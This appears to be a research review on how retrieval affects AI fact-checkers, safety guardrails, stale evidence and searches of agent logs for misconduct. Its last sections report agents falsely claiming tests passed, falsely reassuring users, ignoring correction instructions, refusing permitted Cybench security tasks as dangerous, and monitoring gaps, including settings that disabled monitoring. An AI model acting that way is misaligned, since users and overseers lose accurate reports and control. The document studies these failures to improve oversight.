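Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and no method came close to recovering the loss. The differences between methods are also too small to trust. When the researchers reran the single search with the same settings, it scored 66.0% on FEVER and 51.6% on FEVER 2.0, the same scores as the agent. In that rerun, 32 of the judge's 293 verdicts changed, although its input was identical for all but one claim.

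In a later run that reduced this variation, the gate gained 1 to 4 points over a single search. The agent scored 1.5 points lower than a single search on 714 new Wikipedia claims (95% interval for the difference, −5.2 to +2.1), which makes a large benefit there unlikely. There was no such follow-up for AVeriTeC, where the agent's 6-point lead was the best sign that extra searching might help.

The agent's packets contained complete evidence for 89 claims, compared with 115 for the single search. The agent had found complete evidence for 107 claims while searching, but it left some of that evidence out of the packets for 18 of them. An agent can also find a page and not read it. More searching therefore gives a weak model more chances to make mistakes as well as to find evidence.

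Results from other studies are mixed. Pavlíček and colleagues cite work by McCleary and Ghawaly in which a search agent's accuracy stopped rising after about three searches, and work by Tian and colleagues in which a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER claims. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 an optional second search, which produced a net gain of six correct AVeriTeC verdicts. However, that search returned eight passages instead of three, so the extra passages may explain some of the gain.

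The search agent's failure is weak evidence about how better models would perform, because the agent ran on a model with 9 billion parameters. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that agents using the same search engine differed greatly in how often they found the evidence, so a stronger model that writes better queries might recover more of the loss.

### What the accuracy loss consists of

A retrieval bottleneck does not explain most of the drop on the full Wikipedia collection, although the drop in the full collections appears to support that explanation. For claims that had reference evidence, the tool was right on 101 of 128 with both the small stores and all of Wikipedia. It missed more evidence in the larger collection, where 109 packets were complete instead of 127, but this produced no net increase in errors. The model may have known some of the answers or found other, equally good passages.

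Nearly all the loss came from the 65 claims labelled "not enough information". The tool got 49 of these right with the small stores and only 14 with all of Wikipedia. The small stores held nothing about the subjects of 39 of them, which made abstaining easy for most of the 65. The full collection had related pages, and the judge then usually classified the claim as supported or refuted.

If the labels are right, the judge read too much into passages that were only related, which is an error after retrieval. But FEVER's annotators overlooked more than a quarter of the relevant passages that experts found, so some of these verdicts may be correct and the labels wrong, which the researchers did not check. Either way, a failure to find evidence was not the problem.

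The AVeriTeC results fit better with the view that most errors arise during retrieval. On the 39 claims whose collections held every cited page, the tool rarely retrieved them all, and accuracy fell from 67% with the small stores to 33% with the collections. However, the small stores held the annotators' short answers instead of raw web pages, so some of the drop may have occurred because the raw pages were harder to read.

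### Harmless documents that change a guardrail's verdict

Irrelevant text can also cause judges to make errors. Yining She and colleagues tested this in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*. In many AI products, the assistant adds retrieved documents to the user's request before answering, and a guardrail may screen the combined text. Adding an encyclopedia article about chemistry does not make a request for bomb-making instructions any safer, so the guardrail's verdict should stay the same.

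The researchers calculated a flip rate, which is the number of items whose verdict changes when the documents are added, divided by the total number of items. The flip rate needs no human labels, but it doesn't show which of the two verdicts was right, so they checked that separately.

One study ran five guardrails on 6,795 harmful requests from seven test sets, with and without five Wikipedia passages retrieved for each request using BM25. On average, adding the passages changed the verdict on the request in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst. Its verdict changed in 24% of cases, and about 90% of those changes were from right to wrong.

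Guardrails that screened an assistant's answers changed their verdicts in 8.4% of cases. The researchers labelled 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% were from right to wrong. A guardrail that was stable on requests was not necessarily stable on answers. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, changed its verdicts second-least often on requests but most often on answers, in about 15% of cases.

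One document was enough to cause most of the changes. GPT-oss-20B's flip rate on answers was 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight. Random passages also changed verdicts, though usually somewhat less often than relevant ones. Switching from BM25 to an embedding model reduced the problem but didn't remove it, so better retrieval is unlikely to solve it.

The documents seem to make guardrails more likely to give a verdict of "safe". The researchers tested 1,569 harmless requests that guardrails often block by mistake. The verdict changed in about 14% of cases, but only a third of those changes were from right to wrong. A developer who tested only for false alarms would conclude that the documents had improved the guardrail.

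Two remedies helped little. Setting GPT-oss-120B to reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved documents lowered the flip rate for three of the five on requests and for all five on answers. But when screening requests, four of the five had a larger share of their remaining flips go from right to wrong. A simpler option is to screen requests before adding any documents, although the documents then need a separate check for harmful content.

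All five guardrails date from 2024 or 2025, and a newer study had partly different results. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama Guard 4. The test included 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average. Replacing that explanation with one written for a different prompt caused no notable drop in performance.

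The two results are compatible. A sentence or two about an unrelated slang word is a much smaller distraction than five encyclopedia passages. F1 can also stay the same when individual verdicts change, if corrections and new errors roughly cancel out. Judges differed considerably, and NVIDIA's Nemotron safety model changed its verdicts most often in all four comparisons. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, so a developer using one of them would have to measure its flip rate directly.

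### Judges that ignore the rule they are given

A guardrail that looks up a platform's rules depends on its judge to apply them. Alloula and colleagues tested whether judges do so by changing the safety policy in the prompt. Under one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even a neutral request for help resources. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%.

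Removing the policy made almost no difference to accuracy under the standard policy. The judges had already learned a similar standard in training, so a test with ordinary safety rules can't show whether a judge reads the rules. If a guardrail correctly retrieves an unusual rule but the judge applies its usual standard, the verdict will be wrong despite a perfect retrieval score.

The judges did seem to understand the new policies. When the researchers asked them to sort the same prompts into categories "1" and "2", with the same definitions but no mention of safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well, though still not fully.

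Examples may work better than written policies. AgentAuditor's judge came much closer to a strict standard when given past cases labelled to that standard, and the image guardrail that Yang, Tran and colleagues tested did better with precedents than with a long list of policies. The studies used different models and tasks, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### Partial matches that pass as support

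The fact-checker built by Pavlíček and colleagues tended to abstain when it had enough evidence. Other tools accept evidence too easily. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check a whole answer at once. It receives the answer and search results for every sentence, about 4,000 tokens of evidence on average, and returns a list of claims labelled "supported" or "unsupported". The model is 6.6 times as fast as an earlier tool that extracts and checks claims one by one.

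One of the researchers reviewed 401 of its claims by hand. About 34 of them (about 8.5%) had the wrong label, and in 76% of these errors the tool had marked the claim as supported. It often relied on a passage that matched only part of the claim, or that covered a similar subject at a different time or place. A checker with this weakness could approve Ruritania's $60 fee because a page lists that fee for a neighbouring country, even if the ministry's notice is also in the packet.

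The overall error rate of 8.5% understates the problem for a tool meant to catch false statements, because the share of unsupported claims it accepts matters more. The earlier tool classified about 41% of claims in the test data these answers came from as unsupported. If the same share of the 401 claims was unsupported, the model accepted about 26 of roughly 164 unsupported claims, or 16%, and wrongly rejected only about 3% of the supported ones.

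Some of these errors may have arisen before or during retrieval. Rajendhran and colleagues report that the search results were often noisy, and a judge is more likely to accept a near match when the packet lacks an exact one. The tool also missed some claims in about 29% of the answers. Those claims get no verdict, so neither a better search nor a stricter standard of proof would catch an error in them.

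### Which stage limits accuracy

The two diagnoses are compatible, because the balance between the two kinds of error depends on how often the packet is complete. As before, let r be the probability of a complete packet, a the judge's accuracy with one, and b its accuracy without one. The share of all claims that the judge gets wrong despite complete evidence is r(1 − a), and the share it gets wrong with incomplete evidence is (1 − r)(1 − b). Errors with complete evidence are more common when

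r > (1 − b) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b))

With a = 0.90 and b = 0.50, the tipping point is about 0.83. With the same judge, most errors arise after retrieval if the search delivers complete evidence for 95% of claims, but most occur on claims with missing evidence if it does so for only 60%.

Pavlíček and colleagues' two experiments gave opposing results on this point. The table shows all the errors the single search made on the 228 claims with reference evidence.

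| What happened to the reference evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Some of it was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| It was in the collection, but the search missed some | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but some was left out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| All of it was in the packet, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| The model's reply was unusable | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

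The share of complete packets was 99% with the small stores and about 51% with the full collections. The full-collection figures imply that the judge was wrong on roughly 17% of complete packets and 61% of incomplete ones, which puts the tipping point at about 0.78. These estimates are rough, partly because an AVeriTeC packet counted as complete if it had a passage from every cited page, even if the passage was not the relevant one.

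Counting errors this way can still mislead a developer about what to fix, because it can overstate how many errors better retrieval would remove. With the full collections, 68 of the 90 errors came with incomplete evidence. With the small stores, which roughly simulate near-perfect retrieval, the tool still made 62 errors, only 28 fewer. Even with the missing evidence in hand, the judge would have got many of the same claims wrong for another reason. All 28 of the avoided errors were on AVeriTeC, where the small stores also made the evidence easier to read.

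If a better judge raises a from 0.90 to 0.99 while b stays at 0.50, most errors occur with complete evidence only when the search succeeds more than 98% of the time. Retrieval is therefore likely to become the main limit for more tools as models improve, unless the models also get better at searching. In Usmanova and colleagues' small sample, Claude Opus 4.8 already scored 87.3% on AVeriTeC with the reference evidence. The model with 9 billion parameters scored 65.0% with its small stores.

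For now, a guardrail that chooses among thirty written rules will probably make more errors because the judge does not follow the right rule than because the search misses it. A fact-checker that searches the open web for an obscure claim is more likely to lack the evidence it needs. The main source of error can also change within a single tool. When a company tests a checker on fifty documents, nearly all the errors may come from the judge, but the search may become the larger source of error as the collection grows to millions of passages.

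## Whether outdated sources lead to outdated verdicts

As a collection grows, some of its documents go out of date. If Ruritania raises its visa fee from $60 on 1 July, the old fee can remain in the index, in the judge's memory or in the answer key that testers use to score the tool.

An outdated index or memory can lead the tool to approve an assistant's outdated answer of $60 or flag the correct answer of $75. An outdated answer key makes the score wrong without changing the verdict. If the index, memory and answer key all date from June, the tool approves $60, and the test records a success because the key also lists $60.

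### When the judge remembers an old fact

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested whether language models drop an outdated fact when a search returns the current one. They collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest self-reported training cutoff among their models. The facts include athletes' clubs, companies' quarterly revenue, deaths and the wording of drug labels.

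The researchers used frozen retrieval for 223 of these facts, with ten saved results per fact. Each result had a title, an address and a snippet, the short extract that a search engine displays. The model could open pages or answer straight away. For 62 facts, the search engine had not ranked the page with the current fact in the top ten, so the researchers inserted it to ensure that it was always among the results. An ordinary search would therefore do somewhat worse.

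Search raised every model's accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points when checking claims that gave either the old or the current value. Without search, the models were right on 46% to 58% of the claims they gave a verdict on, which is close to guessing. With search, they were right on 77% to 94%.

Most of the remaining stale answers came from models that had not opened a page. Answers based only on snippets made up 46% of the sample but 78% of its stale answers. They were stale 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened.

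Walters and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, with its own live web search. They told it the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. The model searched PayPal's own website, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on the site. Companies leave old announcements online, so a search limited to an official website can still return outdated information. With live search, Luna answered 54% of the time without opening a page.

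The gap between 6.4% and 1.3% doesn't prove that opening a page prevents stale answers, because the models chose when to open one. Qwen3 8B, the least accurate model on open questions, relied on snippets 76% of the time, so its other weaknesses make snippets look worse. A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence. It used 50 claims that named the former club of a footballer or basketball player who had moved in 2026, so approving any of them was an error. The table shows how many each model approved. (Some totals are below 50 because a model returned an empty reply.)

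| Evidence | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Ten search results to explore | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Current Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, went from 14 errors to none when the page was in the prompt. It had not opened a page in any of those 14 cases. The experiment removed both the need to choose the right page and the need to decide to open it. These pages were also easy to use, since a player's club usually appears in the first line.

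Qwen3 8B approved far more old claims with search results than with no evidence. It probably did well without evidence because it rejected or declined most claims, whether true or false. The search results then gave it apparent support for the old ones. At least one snippet gave the old club for 70% of the sports facts, and at least one gave the current club for 72%. The snippets for drug labels never contained the old wording and rarely contained the new, so a model could learn little from them but was unlikely to be misled.

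Some errors remained even with the page in the prompt. To find out why, Walters and colleagues examined the intermediate layers of three models, the stages of computation that lead to each word. They stated a player's old club in the prompt, added the current page, and measured how strongly each layer favoured each club. When a model failed, the page had still raised the new club's score, so the model had processed the new information, but the old club's score fell much less than in successful cases.

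The model failed 157 checks that required it to find one outdated line in a list of facts. Repeating the question after each opened page corrected 41 of them, though some of those might have come out right in any rerun.

Another remedy is to open the cited page and compare it with the answer. When Walters and colleagues asked questions and requested sources, 27 of the 33 relevant citations in stale answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with only 6 of the 694 citations in current answers. This check would catch many stale answers with few false alarms, but it would miss the PayPal error because the cited article was also out of date.

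### When the packet contains only the old version

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested the harder case in which the only document available is outdated. They collected 317 official positions in medicine, law, software and platform policy that authorities or companies later reversed. One is that American courts should defer to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws, a doctrine the Supreme Court ended in 2024.

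One outdated document made Llama 3.1 8B wrong on 30% of the medical questions it had answered correctly without a document, and Qwen2.5 7B wrong on 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, these rates rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after receiving one outdated document.

A fact-checker's prompt often tells the judge to rely on the documents it is given, so the higher rates probably describe such tools better. This reliance is useful when the documents are current. Six models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly when given up-to-date documents.

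Ahmed and colleagues' results are compatible with the large benefit of search that Walters and colleagues found. The current page was always available in the Walters study, while the old document had no competing passage in the Ahmed study. Most packets contain several passages, so a deployed tool will usually fall somewhere between these two conditions. Using a judge with recent training data doesn't solve the problem, because the models in the Ahmed study could already give the current answer but stopped giving it when shown the old document.

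### Missing, wrong and unhelpful dates

An obvious response is to show the judge when each document was written. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 of the reversals. They gave models the same old document and question twice, changing only the stated date of the question. The old answer was right on the earlier date but wrong on the later one. Qwen2.5 72B switched answers correctly in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7.

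With an added sentence stating when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. The smaller models improved much less.

Dates alone gave a poor result partly because a document's date doesn't show whether the document has been replaced. One from 2015 may still apply in 2026. The judge has to know about the change already or be told. An index would be more useful if it stored the period in which each document applied, such as "until 30 June" for the $60 fee.

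A record of replacements shows which documents are outdated, but gaps in it can lead judges to approve outdated documents. This happened in Shah and colleagues' test of internet standards. The reply format may have hidden some of the judges' uncertainty. When Shah and colleagues later let judges report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 14 of the 24 outdated citations missing from the record. The other three judges used the option at most three times each.

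Developers can also rank newer documents higher. When Ahmed and colleagues tried this with sets of one current and two outdated documents, the share of correct answers that models abandoned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking.

A reranker built on a language model may respond to dates even without a rule telling it to. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) describes a simple test. The experimenters added invented dates to 100 ranked passages, giving the last passage 2025 and each passage above it a date one year earlier, back to 1926 for the first. A reranker that ranked only by recency would reverse the list. A developer can run the same test on a checker's own reranker.

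Wrong dates are common on the web. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and used Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters to search for pages from before each question opened. About a third of the pages still contained later information. At least one page gave strong evidence about the outcome for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one gave the answer outright for 41% and 55%, respectively. A language model made these judgements and agreed with human labels on 76% of a sample.

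Some old pages contained newer information because site owners had updated them or because a sidebar showed recent headlines. One page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a similar example, an article dated January 2024 that reports the Nobel Peace Prize announcement of that October. A tool that discards every page dated before 1 July could therefore discard a ministry page that has an old date but lists the new fee.

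Pages like these can also spoil a test of a fact-checker. A tester who wants to know whether a tool could have checked a claim in 2021 may use a date filter to limit the tool to pages available then. If the filter lets through a page from 2023 that settles the claim, the tool's score will be too high.

El Lahib and colleagues measured this effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Zero is perfect, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.24 with pages that contained no later information and 0.11 with pages that gave strong evidence or the answer itself. They ran this comparison on 93 questions chosen because at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

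A judge can also reach the right verdict while misstating the dates. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, found that models gave a correct answer with a wrong date in the explanation 21.7% of the time on average.

### Outdated answer keys

An outdated answer key can make a tool look wrong even if the tool uses current evidence. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular sets of factual questions. One of them, SelfAware, from 2023, still gives China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

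They first picked out the time-sensitive questions, whose correct answers can change, and then searched the web for current answers in July 2025. They compared these with the answer keys and with the answers of eight language models, using three measures:

- The dataset drift score is the share of time-sensitive questions for which the key differs from the answer found by searching.
- The evaluation misleading rate is the share for which a model's answer matches the search but not the key, so that the model loses credit for a current answer.
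- The temporal alignment gap is the share of a model's answers that match the search minus the share that match the key. It is positive when the model is more up to date than the key.

The table shows the drift scores and the misleading rate for GPT-4o mini. The last column is the misleading rate multiplied by the share of time-sensitive questions, which gives the effect on the whole benchmark's score.

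| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate, GPT-4o mini | Effect on whole score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% | 0.4 points |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 17.1% | 2.4 points |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 24.1% | 2.5 points |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% | 4.5 points |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% | 2.5 points |

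According to these figures, 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive questions had outdated answer keys, and up to 24% of a model's answers to time-sensitive questions were correct but marked wrong. The effect on the whole score is much smaller because the answers to most questions never change. It could still reverse the ranking of two models a few points apart, and it would be far larger on a test made up only of recent facts.

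The highest and lowest drift scores conflict with other results in the study. On BoolQ, GPT-4o mini matched the search on 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions, including 17.1% where it contradicted the key. It matched both on the other 60.7%, so at most 39.3% of the keys can be outdated. On Natural Questions, the model matched only the search on 24.1% of questions and only the key on another 11.0%. The key and the search must disagree in both groups, so at least 35% of the keys look outdated. The study also reports the same two scores as Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on these benchmarks, so the drift scores may well be copying errors.

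The standard of comparison is also a retrieval tool, with the usual weaknesses. Human reviewers checked 105 of its answers and judged 89.5% of them accurate. When the search result is wrong, a perfectly current key can look outdated. If the search has an error rate e, the true share of outdated keys is d, and a wrong search result repeats the old answer with probability q, then

drift score = (1 − d)e + d(1 − eq)

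and therefore

d = (drift score − e) / (1 − e − eq)

With e = 0.105, the drift scores of about 37% for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA correspond to a true share of 29% to 34%, depending on q, and SelfAware's 28% corresponds to 20% to 22%. The doubtful scores of 24% and 64%, if right, would correspond to 15% to 17% and 60% to 67%. Search errors therefore account for a noticeable part of the apparent ageing, but not most of it.

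This correction assumes that the search is equally likely to be wrong about old and new facts. But it may be wrong more often about facts that changed, because the prompt that decided when to stop searching accepted evidence that was not the most recent. The drift scores would then miss some outdated keys. The misleading rates have a separate problem, because GPT-4o mini helped to extract the search answers and was also one of the models tested. It had the highest misleading rate on four of the five benchmarks, and some of its agreement with the search may reflect shared mistakes.

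The alignment gap was positive in 70% of the comparisons, so the models were usually more current than the answer keys. BoolQ comes with a passage for each question, and adding it changed GPT-4o mini's gap from +4.4 to −14.9 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that old passages make models revert to old answers. But BoolQ is a reading test, so models are supposed to follow the passage. For a checker, the result is another sign that an old packet can override a model's newer memory.

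### Questions about change and collections that change

Some questions need old sources as well as new ones. *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,730 questions from Stack Exchange whose answers depend on time, in fields from history to cryptocurrency. For example, a question about how a policy changed after 2008 needs evidence from before and after that year.

Abdallah and colleagues had Llama 3 70B answer the questions and GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 100. The average grade was 77.3 without retrieval. It rose to 80.5 with the documents that human annotators had selected, but fell to 75.6 with the best retriever and 73.8 with BM25.

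Stale documents are unlikely to be the main reason for the lower grades, because nearly half of the questions concern periods before 1900. Abdallah and colleagues suspect that incomplete evidence misled the model. For questions that compare two periods, even the retriever with the best coverage found evidence for only 72% of the required periods in its first ten results. Removing the time expressions from the queries lowered ranking quality only slightly, which suggests that the retrievers mostly matched documents by topic and made little use of the period. But nobody tested directly whether the missing periods caused the lower grades, and a loss of under two points could have other causes.

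Large changes to a collection can also have little effect on which questions it can answer. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) used 203 programming questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, to compare copies of ten related code repositories from October 2024 and October 2025. The number of documents in LangChain's main repository fell by 67% over that year, but the newer collection still supported every key fact needed to answer 202 of the questions.

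LangChain's main repository supplied 51% of the relevant documents in 2024 but only 25% in 2025, when most were in other repositories. For one question about an import error, the number of relevant documents rose from 12, nearly all in the main repository, to 26 across six repositories. A tool that indexed only the main repository could have missed much of this evidence.

Kuissi and colleagues also found that 14 retrievers ranked in nearly the same order on both copies when measured by recall in the top 50 results (rank correlation 0.978, where 1 means an identical order). The order was less stable when they measured how many of the needed facts appeared in the top 20 (0.692). Old questions can therefore remain useful for comparing retrievers, at least in this one technical field and with relevance judged afresh for each copy.

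The result doesn't show that the old answers are still correct. A language model checked whether some document in the new collection supported key facts taken from the original answers, so a leftover page about a discontinued function would count as support.

### When age changes a verdict

An outdated source usually causes an outdated verdict only when the fact has changed, the packet lacks the current version, and the judge follows the old one. Suppose 2% of all claims concern facts that have changed since the last refresh, the packet lacks the current version for 30% of those claims, and the judge then follows the old version 70% of the time. About 0.4% of all verdicts would be outdated (0.02 × 0.3 × 0.7), including 21% of the verdicts on claims about changed facts.

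A general fact-checker can therefore use a somewhat old index without losing much accuracy. The freshness formula's estimate of the share of stale pages overstates the danger, because most edits to a page don't affect the fact in question. The risk is far greater for a tool that verifies prices, officeholders or lists of approved contractors, because many of the claims it checks concern facts that change. Such a tool needs current pages and a judge that opens them.

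A source's age matters little for claims about settled past events if the source was right in the first place. It also matters little when a transcript contains all the evidence.

Sometimes the newer source is the wrong one. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes two opposite errors that models may make when answering legal questions. They may apply a rule that lawmakers have since replaced, or apply the newest rule to events that an older one governs. The paper recommends strictly requiring retrieval to return the version of the law in force at the relevant time.

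A test that contains only outdated answers can't detect false alarms. In a pilot study, Shah and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 citations of replaced internet standards, but it also flagged 43 of 48 answers that cited the same standards for a date when they were still in force. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms to 5.

This problem arises whenever monitors review old sessions. Suppose an AI agent emailed a customer list to an approved contractor in June, and the company removed that contractor from its approved list in August. A monitor that reviews the session in September using the current approved list will flag the email, even though it broke no rule when the agent sent it. To judge the session correctly, the monitor needs the approved list from June, so the index has to keep old versions and the dates each was in effect.

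## Whether log search finds the misconduct it looks for

A monitor can check the customer-list email against June's list of approved contractors only if a search has found that session. If the search misses it, nobody sees the session, whereas a claim still gets a default verdict that somebody can question when a fact-checker's search fails. Readers of a report that lists 113 cases of misconduct therefore can't tell whether the logs hold 120 cases or 1,200.

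### Reading everything or searching first

The alternative to searching is to have a language model read every transcript. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for 252,557 sessions collected over six weeks, 75,076 from the coding tool Claude Code and 177,481 from OpenClaw, a more general AI agent. By the end of an average session, the model was working with about 62,000 tokens in Claude Code and 43,000 in OpenClaw. Reading every session once would therefore take roughly 12 billion tokens. If a reviewer later thinks of a new question, the model may have to read everything again.

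SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI has monitored tens of millions of sessions of its internal coding agents, with no incident of the highest severity in real conversations. But CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the system could cover only 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as strong. METR also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards.

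Searching first takes much less compute, because a program or an index picks out candidate sessions and the model reads only those. The search can return some false matches, since the model can reject them, but it has to be broad because no later step can recover a session it misses.

### How Docent and Inspect Scout choose what a model reads

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, combines the two approaches. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that a query step selects rows from a database of transcripts and their metadata, such as the task and the score. A reading step then calls a language model once for each selected row. Later steps can group the findings by cause. An AI coding agent usually writes the whole plan as a script, so an AI system may determine which transcripts the model never reads. The user can inspect the script and can require approval before each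 reading step runs.

The user describes the behaviour in a written rubric. By default, the model labels each transcript "match" or "no match" and explains its choice with links to the relevant passages. A transcript that the query excluded gets neither label.

Transluce's *Search and clustering* recommends metadata filters to narrow a search. Its example selects runs in which the agent failed, then looks for faults in the test environment that might explain the failures. In a search for cheating, the same filter would exclude the runs where cheating succeeded, because those runs get a passing score.

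A model that reads whole transcripts can also detect things nobody would think to search for. *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a post about Docent, describes a session in which GPT-4o repeatedly failed a task and then began writing nonsense about "chestnut facts".

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the developer Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for searching logs. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, says in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it advised the developers on the design. CAISI has used tools of this kind to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations.

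Scout runs a scanner once on each transcript that passes the user's filters. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes two main types of scanner. A keyword scanner searches for text patterns, such as "password", "secret" and "token". A model scanner sends a language model a question about the transcript and records the answer as a yes or no, a number or a category.

Ordinary settings can make a scanner miss cases. The example search for secrets covers only the agent's messages, so it would miss a password that appears in the output of a command. When a scan fails on some transcripts, Scout reports the errors, but the user can mark the scan as complete without retrying those transcripts.

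The documentation also includes sample code for a custom scanner, which records "true" if the first word of the model's reply is "yes" and "false" otherwise. Dubois and colleagues, whose guide to log analysis uses Scout for its examples, note that models sometimes refuse to assess a transcript. The sample code would record such a refusal as "false", as if the model had found no problem. It would also record a bolded "Yes" as "false", because the reply would start with asterisks. Scout's built-in model scanner avoids this by checking the reply's format and asking again if the format is wrong.

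### Refusals that keywords missed

Dubois and colleagues show how a keyword search can fail on a real problem. They tested agents on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. To estimate roughly how often this happened, they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry".

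The keyword search found a few refusals. But models worded their refusals in many different ways, especially across generations, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. A longer list of phrases would have helped only with wordings that somebody had already seen.

The researchers then had a language model read whole transcripts and sort them into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. They tested this scanner on 400 samples that a researcher had labelled. Its F1 for detecting any refusal was 0.998, and it chose the right category 99.0% of the time.

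Even so, while reviewing these results, the researchers noticed that some models gave up and claimed that the task was unsolvable or the environment was broken, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this. A model searching logs can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar words, but it still depends on someone's description of what counts as a refusal. If the labels used to score it are based on the same description, a high score won't reveal what the description leaves out.

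### What coded search found in TraceDance

Min and colleagues built TraceDance, a system that searches logs for events as well as words. It collects real examples of a particular kind of misbehaviour so that developers can test other models in the same situations. For example, a user might ask for sessions in which an agent says that tests passed without having run them. A short program, called an anchor, scans the logs without using a language model, looking for signs such as tool errors, command arguments, the order of events and keywords. A cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then reads a condensed version of each candidate session and confirms or rejects it.

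For the average successful request, the anchors made about 128,000 session scans and sent on 706 candidates, from which the system built about 40 test cases. The system stops at 50 test cases by default, so it isn't designed to find every case.

The researchers compared three methods on three kinds of misbehaviour, using the same confirmation step throughout. With a budget of 10 million tokens, coded search found an average of 57.0 sessions with confirmed misbehaviour, keyword search found 37.0, and direct reading by the cheap model found 17.3. Direct reading found the fewest partly because it uses about 49,000 tokens per session on average, so 10 million tokens cover only about 200 sessions.

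The comparison somewhat favours coded search because the anchors already existed and the budget didn't include the work of writing them. To find a new kind of misbehaviour, the system has to write, test and often revise a new anchor. But even with all the tokens for building anchors included, an average successful request used 25 million tokens, about a five-hundredth of what a full reading would take.

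Coded search found more cases per dollar but missed many. Min and colleagues took the cases that direct reading had found and checked how many the anchors retrieved.

| Behaviour | Sessions read | Cases found by reading | Also retrieved by coded search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a whole file after an editing conflict | 516 | 8 | 8 (100%) |
| Reassuring the user despite unresolved problems | 120 | 67 | 42 (63%) |
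| Ignoring an explicit instruction to correct an error | 432 | 41 | 31 (76%) |

The anchor for false reassurance searches for a recent tool error, so it missed cases in which the user had reported the problem. The anchor for ignored instructions searches for failure markers, so it missed instructions that appeared in ordinary tool output. A team that relied on the first anchor would undercount false reassurance and might wrongly conclude that it happens only after tool errors.

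An anchor can exclude the behaviour it is meant to find. One request concerned whether agents that install a software package then add it to the project's list of dependencies, as they should. The first anchor required a later edit to that list, so it excluded every session in which the agent never made the edit. A reviewing model found the mistake, and the corrected anchor matched 32 sessions instead of 3.

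TraceDance's automatic checks are better at detecting false matches than misses. They require at least 25% of the checked candidates to be real cases, and they flag searches that return very few candidates. An anchor that retrieves only 100 of 1,000 existing real cases could pass both checks. That is enough for building a test set, which needs only a few dozen good examples, but not for measuring how often agents misbehave.

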